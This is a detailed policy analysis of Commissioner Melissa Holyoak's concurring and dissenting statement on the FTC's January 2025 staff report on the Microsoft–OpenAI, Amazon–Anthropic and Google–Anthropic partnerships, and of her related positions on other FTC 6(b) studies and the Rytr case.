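# Commissioner Holyoak's statement on the FTC's January 2025 report on AI partnerships

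## The FTC's study of cloud companies and AI developers, 2024–2025

The *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) explains in two pages Holyoak's vote at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition and consumer protection law. Holyoak supported the release of an FTC staff report on three partnerships between cloud providers, which rent out computing power, and developers of AI models: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. She opposed Section 5 of the report, which discussed how the partnerships might affect competition.

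The FTC has up to five commissioners, and by law no more than three may belong to the same party (Inside Privacy, *FTC Returns to Bipartisan Commission with Confirmation of Two New Republican Commissioners*, 2024). In January 2025 the Democrats were Lina Khan, who chaired the agency, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and the Republicans were Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson (ACA International, 2024). Holyoak had been solicitor general in the Utah attorney general's office, where she oversaw the state's appeals and its antitrust and data privacy divisions, according to her FTC biography. She took office on 25 March 2024, and Ferguson, a former solicitor general of Virginia, followed on 2 April. Neither had a say in starting the study, which the three Democrats had approved 3-0 in January 2024.

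### The power to demand answers

The FTC conducted the study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to order companies to file "reports or answers in writing to specific questions" about their business, conduct, management and relations with other companies (govinfo). It can require the answers under oath. The FTC does not need to suspect anyone of breaking the law, and it can use these orders for wide-ranging studies with no specific law-enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025).

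The orders are still compulsory. A company may petition the FTC to narrow or cancel one, but if it fails to answer, the FTC can ask a court to compel it to do so. After a notice of default and a thirty-day grace period, the company owes a penalty for each further day it doesn't answer.

Under Section 6(f), the FTC may publish the portions of companies' answers that serve the public interest. It may not publish trade secrets, or commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential, though it can share such material with other law enforcement agencies under conditions of secrecy. In the letter sent with the 2024 orders, Tabor (2024), the FTC's secretary, promised companies ten days' notice before the agency disclosed anything they had marked confidential, with some statutory exceptions. Tabor also said that confidential business information would appear only in aggregate or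 anonymous form. This is why many sentences in the published report have "one CSP partner" (cloud service provider) as their subject, and why much of the rest is redacted.

### The orders of January 2024

The FTC normally learns about a large acquisition because the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the companies to notify it first. *Cloud service-AI partnerships* (Weber and Levesque, 2025) explains why the companies did not have to report these deals. Microsoft's investment did not give it control of OpenAI as the Act defines control, and OpenAI was exempt as a nonprofit. Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, a form of debt that later turns into shares, and investors do not have to report such notes until the notes convert.

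The FTC had no filings for deals worth billions of dollars. On 25 January 2024, it announced orders to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, giving them 45 days to respond. Khan said the study would show whether investments by dominant companies "risk distorting innovation and undermining fair competition". The companies kept supplying information through September 2024.

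Each order contained five specifications, or sets of demands. Staff reprinted them in an appendix to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the report on which Holyoak voted. In condensed form they asked for:

1. every agreement behind the partnership, and the company's strategic reasons for entering it;
2. the company's influence over its partner, including any say in products, prices and hiring, the subjects of regular meetings, and rights such as board seats;
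3. analyses for senior management of the deal's likely effects, on competition among other things;
4. senior management's documents since January 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access, limits on the partner's freedom to set prices or terms, competitive conditions in cloud computing and generative AI, and the company's willingness to supply others;
5. whatever the company had already given to other governments in similar inquiries.

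The FTC sent no orders to rival cloud providers, smaller AI developers or customers. Staff had picked the three largest partnerships they could identify from public reporting and asked few questions, because the deals were changing quickly and staff wanted a timely answer. They acknowledged the limits of this approach, writing that the report "is not a formal legal or economic analysis". The orders could give staff a good view of the contracts and of what managers at five companies thought they were getting from them.

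### The money

Section 4 of the report, on pages 16 to 29, sets out the terms of the partnerships. Footnotes that begin "Respondent Document Submission" cite material that companies submitted under the FTC's orders, while other footnotes cite newspapers, press releases and company blogs. The headline investment totals come from these public sources, and staff published none from the companies' own files.

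| Partnership | Reported investment by the cloud provider | Reported cloud spending promised by the AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's second $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investments add up to $24.3 billion, which the FTC's technology blog described as "more than $20 billion". The less precise figure is probably better, since the column mixes money paid with money pledged. For Microsoft, staff added a reported $750 million from October 2024 to the $13 billion in "total funding commitments" listed in its securities filing. Google's figure combines an earlier $550 million with an agreement to invest up to $2 billion.

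The right-hand column shows what staff called circular spending, in which the cloud provider invests in the AI developer and the developer commits to spend a large part of the investment on that provider's cloud. Amazon's first investment in Anthropic, for example, was $4 billion. According to press reports, Anthropic's contract of September 2023 required it to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. If Anthropic keeps to the contract, Amazon will receive revenue equal to that investment and still hold its stake in Anthropic.

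Amazon still has to buy chips, buildings and electricity to deliver the service, so the stake is not free. Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar of cloud service costs Amazon 60 cents to provide. Then $4 billion of service costs $2.4 billion, which is what Amazon has really paid for its $4 billion stake. If Amazon could have sold the same capacity to somebody else at the same price, it saves nothing. Anthropic needed computing power anyway, and the contract did not stop it from also promising Google at least $3 billion, which on the reported figures is more than Google had invested.

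All these sums were public before the report came out, but the companies' files added evidence about their motives. At least one company had said publicly that its investment and the cloud contract were separate and decided by different teams. Staff found documents suggesting that multiple companies saw the two as linked. One cloud provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. One provider noted that its risk was small because it could resell the equipment or use it itself if the AI developer ran out of money.

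The chapter's evidence on discounts is weaker. Staff found in the files that some AI developers paid much less for computing than certain advertised prices, even though advertised discounts were already large. Google, for example, offered the public about 56% off some specialised AI hardware over a three-year term. But staff conceded that they could not tell how the partners' discounts compared with those of other big customers, because big customers negotiate privately and the study had not covered the others' rates.

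### Ownership and control

The report relies on press coverage for details of ownership. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion, and staff knew of no public disclosure of what kind of ownership Microsoft had. News reports also described revenue sharing in all three partnerships, in which the cloud provider receives part of what the developer's models earn. The internal documents confirmed this practice for more than one partnership, without names or percentages. They also showed that some of the companies saw an outright takeover of the AI developer as possible, while others were less keen on the idea.

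The orders were most useful in revealing the cloud providers' rights short of ownership. At least one partnership let the provider's executives consult with or advise the AI developer, and at least one entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions. Staff said the partners had used such rights to different extents. The public record included only the more visible ties: Microsoft's observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in 2024, and a director who sat on both companies' boards for over three years.

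The exclusivity terms show the same division. Microsoft and OpenAI had themselves announced that Microsoft was OpenAI's "exclusive cloud provider". Parity was a less familiar term. In at least one partnership, it effectively required the AI developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those it sold through its own API (application programming interface, which lets customers' software send requests to a model). The developer could not launch a new model on its own service first, or keep a substantially better version there to draw customers away from the cloud provider. Staff did not name the companies.

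Throughout Section 4, the report usually doesn't identify which partnerships have a given contract term, which limits how the findings can be used. The study covered only three partnerships, so "at least one" could mean a single unusual contract or all three. Staff warned that each term might not apply to every partnership, but readers usually cannot tell which partnership a sentence describes.

### Technology, staff and data

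All three cloud providers also build their own AI models, so it matters what they could learn from a partner. Multiple partnerships gave the provider access to core technology such as the models, training methods or source code, in some cases with the right to test it or sell products based on it. One provider described its partnership internally as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already said in a 2023 interview that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

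Employees also carried knowledge between the companies. At least one partnership provided for employees to join teams at the other company and spend most of their time there, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. In return, the AI developers got engineers who could help when a model failed to run properly on the cloud provider's machines. An ordinary customer might have had to pay extra for this help.

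Data also moved in both directions, or was meant to. One cloud provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's, and in at least one case an AI developer sought, or planned to seek, training data from the provider's products. Providers also saw business figures, and one followed its partner's weekly revenue trends. Another wrote that its partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", a phrase the FTC repeated on its blog. Such knowledge is useful to a company deciding where to put data centres and what to put in them.

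Anthropic had publicly described helping Amazon develop its Trainium AI chips. The internal documents showed that at least one provider also had a defensive motive for such work, which was to make sure that a major AI developer did not train its models only on a competitor's chips.

The last group of terms concerns products, and most of it was already public. Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine and its office software. Amazon sold access to Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, its platform for renting models, and reportedly planned to use Claude in the Alexa voice assistant. Staff learned from the files that the AI developers hoped to reach business customers through the cloud platforms, and that at least one intended to put those platforms ahead of its own service.

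### The vote

On 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president, the FTC's commissioners voted 5-0 "to allow staff to issue the report", according to the agency's press release. The vote only authorized publication, which helps explain how a commissioner could vote for release and still dissent from a chapter. According to a notice on the cover, the views in the report are those of the staff who wrote it and not necessarily those of the Commission or any commissioner.

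A commissioner who found most of the report worth publishing could vote yes and explain any objections in a separate statement. Holyoak did this, as did Ferguson (2025) in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, and each joined the other's statement. Such statements have no legal force, and Section 5 stayed in the report. Voting no would have been a stronger protest, but it would not have blocked publication because three Democrats were in favour.

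## Holyoak's objections to other FTC reports, July 2024 to January 2025

Holyoak had disagreed with her colleagues over two earlier staff reports, both from 6(b) studies. In July 2024 she voted against releasing one, and in September she voted to publish the other but rejected its recommendations. Each time, she explained what she expected of a 6(b) study.

### Pharmacy benefit managers

Pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) run the drug coverage in health plans. They set up pharmacy networks, decide which drugs a plan covers, negotiate with drug makers over which drugs make that list, and sell some drugs by mail. On 9 July 2024 the FTC released an interim staff report on the six largest PBMs, subtitled "The Powerful Middlemen Inflating Drug Costs and Squeezing Main Street Pharmacies". Commissioners voted 4-1 to release it, as the law firm Covington noted in *Federal Trade Commission Asserts Significant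 Anticompetitive Harms in Interim Staff Report* (2024). Holyoak cast the only vote against. Ferguson, the other Republican, supported the release in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024).

As Utah's solicitor general, Holyoak had backed legal action against pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs). In her *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), she agreed that the public needed a detailed review of PBMs' pricing but objected that staff had not carried one out.

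Holyoak compared the 2024 report with the FTC's 2005 report on PBMs, which the commissioners had approved 4-0. The earlier report found that prices were typically lower at mail-order pharmacies the large PBMs owned than at those they did not. Staff cited it once in 2024, in a footnote, and did not explain why they had reached a much more negative view. The FTC had also put a warning on the 2005 report's cover, telling readers not to assume that it reflected current conditions. Holyoak accepted that the market might have changed since 2005, but objected that the FTC added the warning before staff had done any new market analysis.

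She also found no evidence that PBMs had market power, which the Supreme Court defines as the ability to raise prices profitably by restricting output. Staff had shown that a few companies now handled most of the business, which can happen because competition has failed or because those companies offered better terms. To tell which, staff would have needed to look at prices, but they had not measured how PBMs' practices affected the prices consumers pay.

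The report gave two examples, the generic versions of the cancer drugs Gleevec and Zytiga. Pharmacies belonging to the three biggest PBMs often received 20 to 40 times the average cost of acquiring these drugs, and much more than independent pharmacies received. Holyoak replied that nobody had shown the two drugs to be representative, and that staff had not worked out who bore the cost. She also wanted to see the overall price of the service, because an employer might overpay for one drug and recover the money elsewhere in its contract.

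Khan (2024), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, answered for the three Democrats. She noted that the top three PBMs' share of prescription claims had grown from 52% in 2004 to close to 80%, and that the 2005 report used data from 2002 and 2003. Both are good reasons to distrust the old findings, but they don't establish new ones. On prices, Khan cited only the same two drugs and some newspaper investigations, which Holyoak did not accept as research. Khan argued more convincingly that markups of this size on cancer drugs were worth publishing while staff kept working. Holyoak's point about representativeness was a good reason to narrow the conclusions and drop the subtitle, but less clearly a reason to publish nothing.

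Holyoak did not think that calling the report "interim" excused its faults. She thought staff should wait if they were still analysing data, and the FTC should go to court if companies were withholding it. In *Reports of the Current FTC's Intellectual Integrity Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Gilman (2024) thought the report poor and recommended Holyoak's dissent instead. Gilman also wrongly suspected that no further PBM report would ever appear.

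### Social media and streaming companies

The September 2024 case is a closer precedent for the AI statement, because in both cases Holyoak concurred in publication and dissented from part of the contents. The staff report concerned the data practices of nine social media and video streaming companies and completed a study that the FTC had begun in December 2020, during Trump's first term. Holyoak's response was nineteen pages long.

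Holyoak praised eight of the report's findings. For example, when users asked for their data to be deleted, some companies only removed the identifying details. None reported treating the data of 13- to 17-year-olds differently from adults' data when sharing it. Some said their systems could recognise users aged 13 or 14, but they relied on other means, such as asking, to identify anyone younger. Holyoak thought these findings were valuable because the information came from the companies themselves. She also thought it useful to confirm officially what many people already knew, such as the companies' dependence on advertising. She wrote that she would have ended her statement there if the report had ended with those findings.

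In the report, staff also told companies that they "should" collect less data, share less of it and test their automated systems more strictly. Holyoak objected that this was regulation without the procedures Congress requires for making rules. Staff had written in a footnote that ignoring their advice would not necessarily break the law. But the official who wrote the preface headed the FTC's consumer protection bureau and could decide which cases to bring, and some of the companies were already under FTC orders. A company's lawyers might therefore treat the recommendations as requirements.

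Holyoak also wanted staff to consider the downsides of their recommendations. She asked whether small businesses would lose a cheap way to find customers if companies collected less data. She also asked whether a plumber who earns advertising money from repair videos would stop making them, and what would happen to families who can't afford a plumber and learn from the videos. She did not claim to know the answers. She argued that unqualified recommendations in a 6(b) report should rest on an "accurate assessment of the relevant tradeoffs", including any benefits of the practice that staff want to change.

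Holyoak's remarks on AI came mostly in her discussion of free speech. Staff wanted stricter testing of algorithms and AI for bias, reliability and accuracy, and referred to "harmful use of AI" without defining the phrase. Holyoak feared that social media companies would respond by changing what their systems recommend or remove, perhaps making news on controversial subjects harder to find in the weeks before the November election. Staff had said they did not endorse censoring political views, but she thought this disclaimer could not undo the effect of the rest of the report.

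This part of the statement is weaker because Holyoak's evidence that social media companies give in to official pressure involved the White House and other federal officials, and she gave no case of a company changing its moderation because of an FTC staff report. She made a better point about testing for racial bias, which may require a company to know or guess its users' race. Staff were worried about companies inferring this kind of sensitive information, but they did not say whether that concern or testing for bias should take priority.

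### The Rytr case

At the same September meeting, Holyoak supported a new rule against buying and selling fake reviews (*Oral Remarks of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024). Six days later, she opposed an FTC case about software that could write such reviews.

Rytr sold an AI writing tool with 43 functions, one of which drafted customer reviews from a few keywords. The FTC alleged that the drafts contained invented details and that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts. Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer such a function again. The commissioners approved the case 3-2 on party lines. It was the only case in the agency's AI enforcement sweep that did not pass unanimously, according to *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*.

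Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In a second *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), Holyoak argued that the injury was speculative because the FTC did not allege that anyone had posted any of the drafts. She also argued that the FTC gave the tool no credit for helping honest customers. In her example, someone reviewing dog shampoo might read a draft that mentioned shedding, remember that their own dog had been shedding more, and write a more useful review. She warned that punishing a neutral tool for its possible misuse would undermine innovation in AI.

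Few people could honestly write 10,000 reviews, and Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the heaviest users' drafts seemed likely to be fake if used. The law also covers likely injury as well as actual injury. Her objection to banning the function altogether is more convincing than her doubt that it did any harm.

Ferguson (2024) argued more broadly against acting early in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Holyoak joined. He wrote that nobody yet understood what generative AI could become, and that this was a reason for the FTC to hold back. He did not object to applying ordinary law to AI companies, and on the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. By December 2025 he led the FTC, which set aside the Rytr order that month, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against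 AI Company Rytr* (2025).

### The complaint about timing

By January 2025 Holyoak also objected to the timing of reports, whatever they contained. On 16 January, four days before Trump's inauguration, Khan held a closed meeting on law-enforcement matters. Holyoak voted against holding it and abstained from everything decided there. In her *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) she called it "wholly improper" for a "lame-duck Commission" to speed up cases, propose rules or "issue interim findings from ongoing 6(b) studies".

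Holyoak counted more than thirty votes since 1 January, including eight final consent orders, seven proposed settlements, five complaints and three reports from 6(b) studies. She doubted that commissioners had time to consider each matter properly. She also objected that new lawsuits and proposed rules would leave the next administration to spend scarce resources defending them.

Holyoak did not say whether the AI report was one of the three. In one footnote she cited only a second pharmacy report, published on 14 January, and in another she noted that the FTC had yet to announce several of the matters. On 17 January the FTC released two more documents from 6(b) studies, the AI report and a set of summaries on "surveillance pricing", so the third report in her count was probably the AI report. If so, the commissioners had voted on it by 16 January, before the FTC announced the result.

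Surveillance pricing is the FTC's name for using personal data, such as location or browsing history, to charge customers different prices. Holyoak objected to the term when the FTC's study began in July 2024, because it suggested that the practice was sinister before anyone had studied it. The commissioners launched the study unanimously but split 3-2 over publishing the summaries, according to the FTC's press release.

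Ferguson (2025), joined by Holyoak, wrote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the majority was rushing to meet a "nakedly political deadline" less than six months into the study. He objected that staff were publishing early impressions that new information could overturn, and that companies might cooperate less if they expected the FTC to release damaging material before they had finished answering.

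The summaries also relied on hypothetical cases, such as a new parent who searches for baby thermometers and sees the expensive ones first. The FTC attributed this to the confidentiality rules for 6(b) studies, but staff described real contract terms in the AI report, which came out the same day under the same rules. Staff compared their early observations in the summaries to preprints and draft chapters. Ferguson was not persuaded, because the FTC can compel companies to hand over information and so has duties that people in other fields do not.

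### Why Holyoak supported the second pharmacy report

The second pharmacy report, which came out the same week, also presented interim findings from an unfinished study, but the commissioners voted 5-0 to release it. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Holyoak joined, Ferguson (2025) said he would have preferred to wait for a final report, but "that alone is not good enough reason" to withhold staff's work. Two days later, Holyoak called the release of interim findings wholly improper.

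Taken literally, the two positions conflict. They are easier to reconcile if lateness counted against a report but the quality of its evidence decided the matter. Ferguson called the second pharmacy report "largely empirical". Staff had expanded their analysis from two drugs to 51, covering all the specialty generics for which they had relevant data from the three largest PBMs. According to the FTC, the PBMs had paid their own pharmacies more than independent ones for nearly every drug examined, and the PBMs' pharmacies had taken in over $7.3 billion above the drugs' estimated cost between 2017 and 2022.

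This was much of what Holyoak had asked for in July. It also suggested that the two cancer drugs were less unusual than she had feared, at least among specialty generics. The report covered only specialty generics, so it could not settle whether PBMs raised the cost of medicine overall. Holyoak supported it anyway, which suggests that she did not require a complete economic study before publication. Agreement may also have been easier because members of Congress from both parties had been pressing the FTC for its findings on PBMs.

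Ferguson took the timing objection further than Holyoak did. In December 2024 he opposed a rule against hidden ticket and rental fees because he thought the incoming administration should decide, but Holyoak voted for it, according to The Intercept's *Republicans Said the FTC Was Too Politicized*. As chair, Ferguson rescinded five requests for public information that Khan had approved on the eve of the inauguration. He said he did so because of how they had been issued, not because of their substance.

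The Democrats had already answered the general complaint. In December, after Ferguson and Holyoak objected to the timing of an earlier case, Bedoya said, "We are not on vacation," and added that Americans expect their government to keep working during a transition. In July, Khan had argued that an agency spending public money on an investigation must inform the public "as findings become available".

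The reply is strong for staff reports. A new chair who inherits a lawsuit must either fight it or drop it, whereas nobody has to defend a staff report in court, and the next leadership can ignore it. The charge of haste is harder to dismiss, but it fits the pricing study better than the AI study. The pricing study was less than six months old when the FTC published its summaries. The AI study had been running for almost a year, and the companies had stopped supplying information the previous September.

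## What the statement of 17 January 2025 says, and how strong its objection is

Holyoak opened with the promise of AI and the business climate that had put the United States ahead in developing it. She quoted Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case, which praised the country's "tolerant attitude toward innovation and new industry". The FTC's enforcement decisions change how companies behave, so she wanted the agency to "act circumspectly to keep America first when it comes to AI". She thought 6(b) studies could help by improving the FTC's understanding of AI markets.

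FTC staff shared Holyoak's view that AI has promise. In their report's conclusion, they wrote that AI could "benefit consumers and make American businesses more effective", citing her July 2024 testimony to Congress. Her statement opens with almost the same words.

Holyoak explained why she concurred. She recalled that she had opposed "misguided 6(b) analysis" before, citing the first pharmacy report, but this time she thought staff had provided "a more granular understanding than previously available" of a few important partnerships. She noted that some of the analysis relied on press coverage, and that some of what staff described might be normal in other markets. She didn't name any findings she valued, although in September she had listed eight from the social media report.

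Holyoak dissented in half a sentence, writing that she was "dissenting from Section 5 and sharing the concerns Commissioner Ferguson articulates in his statement". She gave no reasons of her own, so the strength of her objection to Section 5 of the report depends on Ferguson's argument, which is one paragraph long. She did not repeat the complaint about timing that she had made in a separate statement the day before.

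### Ferguson's argument

Ferguson did not want the FTC to rush to regulate AI, because that could strangle the technology or drive it to hostile countries. But he also thought AI might be the most serious challenge the big technology companies had faced since they became dominant, and he wanted the FTC to make sure that they "do not control AI innovators in order to blunt any potential competitive threats". Staff raised much the same worry in Section 5 of the report, so he was objecting to their evidence, not their choice of subject.

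The statement argues that the study, which took less than a year and covered only three partnerships between five companies, could not support sweeping claims about where AI was heading, "or even about the partnerships themselves". It says staff admitted this by hedging throughout the chapter and by stating that an analysis of the effects on competition was "beyond the scope of this report". It concludes that the FTC should not have published "speculation about what the future may hold", and that readers should skip the chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

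The point about speed is the weaker half of the objection. Ferguson himself accepted that a quick study may have been appropriate because the industry was changing so fast. Staff lacked evidence from rival cloud providers, smaller AI developers and customers, and more months with the same five companies would not have produced it.

Ferguson's argument also has a gap. His premise is that the study was too small to support broad conclusions, but he wanted the FTC to leave out speculation. A study can be too small to show that a deal harms competition and still be good enough to show where harm is plausible. His conclusion also requires that the FTC should not publish possibilities it hasn't tested, and he did not argue for that. He also criticized staff for hedging, though they would have deserved more criticism if they hadn't hedged.

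The chapter, on pages 29 to 37 of the report, raises three concerns. Whether the FTC should have held it back depends on how much of it was speculation.

### Computing power and talent

The first concern arises because cloud providers invest in AI developers and also sell the computing power that every AI developer needs. A provider that owns part of one developer might gain when that developer's competitors struggle, so the FTC's staff thought the provider "might consider limiting access" for those competitors. The staff also thought rival cloud providers could be affected, because if a contract ties a very large customer to one provider, the others lose business that could have paid for their expansion.

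The best evidence is an internal document from 2023, in which one cloud provider wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing power and could not commit to long contracts. According to another document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, which encouraged "hoarding behavior".

These documents show that there was a shortage and that it hurt startups. Staff reasonably inferred that the partnerships' huge needs may have contributed, but general demand would also explain the shortage. Microsoft and Amazon both told investors in 2024 that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted. Staff cited no document showing that a provider held back computing power to hurt its partner's competitors. They left open whether the provider that had turned startups away in 2023 could serve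 them by the time of the report.

The pages on talent are the weakest in the chapter. Staff called it an "open question" whether the partnerships would concentrate skilled people in a few companies. They had documents describing such people as rare, including one that said only a few groups in the world understood a particular method. But none of their examples of cloud providers hiring away a startup's leaders came from the three partnerships in the study. The examples were Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Google's with Character.AI and Amazon's with Adept.

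### Switching costs

The second concern is that the partnerships could make it harder for an AI developer to leave its cloud provider or to use several at once. Some barriers are contractual, such as exclusivity terms and promises to spend billions of dollars with one provider, and others are technical. Amazon and Google each design AI chips that customers can use only through that company's cloud, and software written for one type of chip may not run on another. A developer that relies on Amazon's chips would have to rewrite some of its software to change cloud providers.

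FTC staff illustrated the technical barriers with OpenAI's move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced in July 2019 that OpenAI would move its services there. In December 2020, somebody at OpenAI changed the public code for GPT-2, one of its earlier language models, and labelled the change "move to azure". Staff wrote that this suggested OpenAI was still moving 17 months after the announcement.

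The two dates are facts, but the 17-month migration is inferred from one label on one change. OpenAI may have moved its important systems much sooner and left old code until last. The example also concerns a company moving to its partner's cloud, not leaving it. It suggests that changing clouds can be slow for any AI developer, but it can't show how much a partnership adds to the difficulty.

The contracts are better evidence of that, since a developer that has promised to spend billions with one provider has less to spend elsewhere. But Anthropic had partnerships with both Amazon and Google, and staff did not discuss this counterexample in their pages on switching. They acknowledged that they could not tell whether developers could have obtained money and computing power without accepting the other terms.

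In one passage, staff went further than their evidence. They had not measured the partnerships' benefits or the lock-in, but they wrote that, if developers felt they had few alternatives, any benefits "do not eliminate concerns arising from the potential lock-in effects".

### Sensitive information

The third concern is that cloud providers could use what they learn from AI developers to build competing products. The companies' files support this part of the chapter most strongly. At least one provider regularly received financial and business information. Another provider wrote that working with its partner would help it "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining models. One company described a risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research.

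FTC staff also looked at the platforms on which cloud providers rent out models. A provider offers its own models there alongside other developers' models, and can see which ones customers use. Staff reported that at least one provider had data comparing the use of its own models with the use of other companies' models, and used that data in business decisions.

The chapter documents that a provider had the data and acted on it. It doesn't establish that the data gave the provider an advantage over other developers, though that is a fairly safe inference. Staff left open whether providers were copying the kinds of model that sold well or avoiding areas where someone else's model was already successful. Holyoak's remark about other markets applies here, since supermarkets also know which brands sell when they plan their own. The concern is real, but much of it would remain if the partnerships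 ended, because a provider can watch every model on its platform, whether or not it has invested in the developer. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models in May 2024.

### Should the FTC have published the chapter?

The first argument for publishing the report is that staff wrote it carefully. They used "could" and "might" throughout, and as Weber and Levesque point out, they did not define a market or use the word "monopoly". They also gave companies no instructions, so Holyoak's complaint in September, that staff were regulating by telling companies what they "should" do, would not have applied.

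Staff also named the evidence that a proper analysis would need, including information from companies outside the study, the availability of substitutes, and what cloud providers without such partnerships could learn about AI developers. This list is useful to a member of Congress deciding what to ask next.

Staff quoted the documents about startups, hoarding and cloning, and reported the finding about model usage, only in this chapter. Anyone who took Ferguson's advice to skip it would miss some of the newest evidence in the report. Holyoak objected less strongly than Ferguson. She disagreed with some of the report's "contents or implications", but wrote that what staff had described "deserves attention from policymakers and the American public".

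The best argument against publishing is that hedges get lost when other people repeat a claim. For example, on the day the report was released, Khan said in the FTC's press release that it shed light on how such partnerships "can create lock-in", expose sensitive information and keep important resources from startups. Although "can" might mean only that these things are possible, saying that a report sheds light on how something happens normally implies that the report established that it does happen. Staff had not established that the partnerships deprived startups of anything.

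*Microsoft, Google*, an article about the report on the German news site heise online, omits even the "can". It has Khan saying that the report sheds light on how the partnerships "lead to lock-ins", although the change may have come from translating her words into German and back.

The FTC also announced in its press release that Khan would issue a separate statement, which might have explained how she read the evidence. She seems never to have published one. The announcement was still on the FTC's web page in December 2025, and Weber and Levesque's August 2025 article cites both Republicans' statements but none by Khan on the report.

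Khan's remarks are harder to blame on the chapter, because she had voiced similar suspicions when the study began and could have repeated them if staff had published only the contract terms. The FTC's summary of the three concerns, elsewhere in the same press release, kept most of the hedges. The FTC's technology blog did too, and staff added six questions for future research there, such as whether cloud providers steer customers towards their own models.

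Holyoak could have drawn a better objection from her own earlier work. In September she had argued that staff should weigh a practice's benefits before recommending changes to it. Staff made no recommendations this time, but they wrote at length about possible harms and very little about benefits in the same chapter. One possible benefit is that discounted computing power allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to compete with Google and Microsoft at all. This objection would have been more specific than Ferguson's and difficult for staff to answer.

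The objection is a better argument for shortening the chapter than for removing it. Staff could have moved the documents about startups and model usage into Section 4 of the report, dropped the pages on talent, and kept a list of what they did not know. Readers would have lost little, and Ferguson would have had much less material to criticize as speculation.

### Holyoak's own claims

Holyoak did not always keep to the standard she had endorsed. Ferguson had argued, with her support, that the study was too limited for broad conclusions about the industry. Yet she drew one from what she called "snapshots" of three partnerships, writing that the report "leaves no doubt" about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping how AI products and markets develop.

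The claim is modest and, given the size of the three companies' investments, almost certainly true. But most of the FTC staff's claims were also modest, and the staff hedged theirs.

Her proposal for future research is harder to reconcile with the dissent. After writing that the report "has limitations", she turned to a subject that staff had not covered rather than to Section 5 of the report. She suggested studying whether contracts between cloud providers and AI developers include terms "intended to reshape consumer-facing products or experiences in ways that restrict free speech". For example, a cloud provider might require a developer to make its chatbot refuse certain political questions.

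She gave three reasons to suspect this, and none came from the documents companies submitted for the study. The first was a sentence in the report's chapter on AI technology, where the FTC's staff noted that platforms may use generative AI for content moderation without users knowing. The staff cited a public OpenAI blog post from August 2023.

The second was that some companies offering cloud services had engaged in "lopsided censorship". One of her two sources was a footnote in Holyoak (2024), *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, her own statement on a case about an online sneaker shop's refunds. In that footnote she argued that breaking up large technology companies would not by itself end their hostility to conservatives. As evidence she cited political donations, including $2.16 million from Alphabet employees and their families to Kamala Harris's presidential campaign,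 nearly 40 times what Trump had received. Donations are some evidence of employees' politics, but they don't show whether their employer censored anyone.

Her other source was *Weaponizing Terms of Service* (2024), a report by Senator Ted Cruz's staff at the Senate Commerce Committee. Of the five companies in the FTC study, the page she cited mentions only Google, as the owner of YouTube. YouTube had taken down a video of a panel about face masks with Florida's governor and blocked an episode of Cruz's podcast. These were decisions about what a video site hosts and involved no contract with an AI developer.

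The rest of the Senate report is more relevant than the page Holyoak cited. Its case studies concern Slack, Eventbrite and Bonterra, which sell software or online services to organisations. Slack closed the account of Libs of TikTok, a conservative group, because of the group's posts on other sites. This shows that a supplier can use its terms of service to punish a customer's speech, which is close to what Holyoak feared from cloud providers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the examples "may be viewed as mere anecdotes" but credited the staff with finding out how the companies had made their decisions.

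Holyoak's third reason was that some cloud providers and AI developers had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would build or use AI. She cited an interim report by staff of the House Judiciary Committee for this. Such a commitment could be written into a contract between two companies, but she gave no example of this happening.

Holyoak did not mention a better lead in the FTC's own report, a footnote in which the FTC's staff quoted Microsoft advertising "responsible AI content filtering" as a feature of OpenAI's models on its cloud. A study could examine whether the partnership contract influenced the decision about what those filters would block.

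The proposal therefore has the same form as Section 5 of the report. Holyoak described something the partnerships might do, used "may" to avoid claiming that they did it, and suggested that someone look into it. Staff had stronger evidence, because at least some of it came from the companies' files. In her defence, a two-page statement by one commissioner carries less weight than a report under the FTC's name, and readers expect it to contain opinions.

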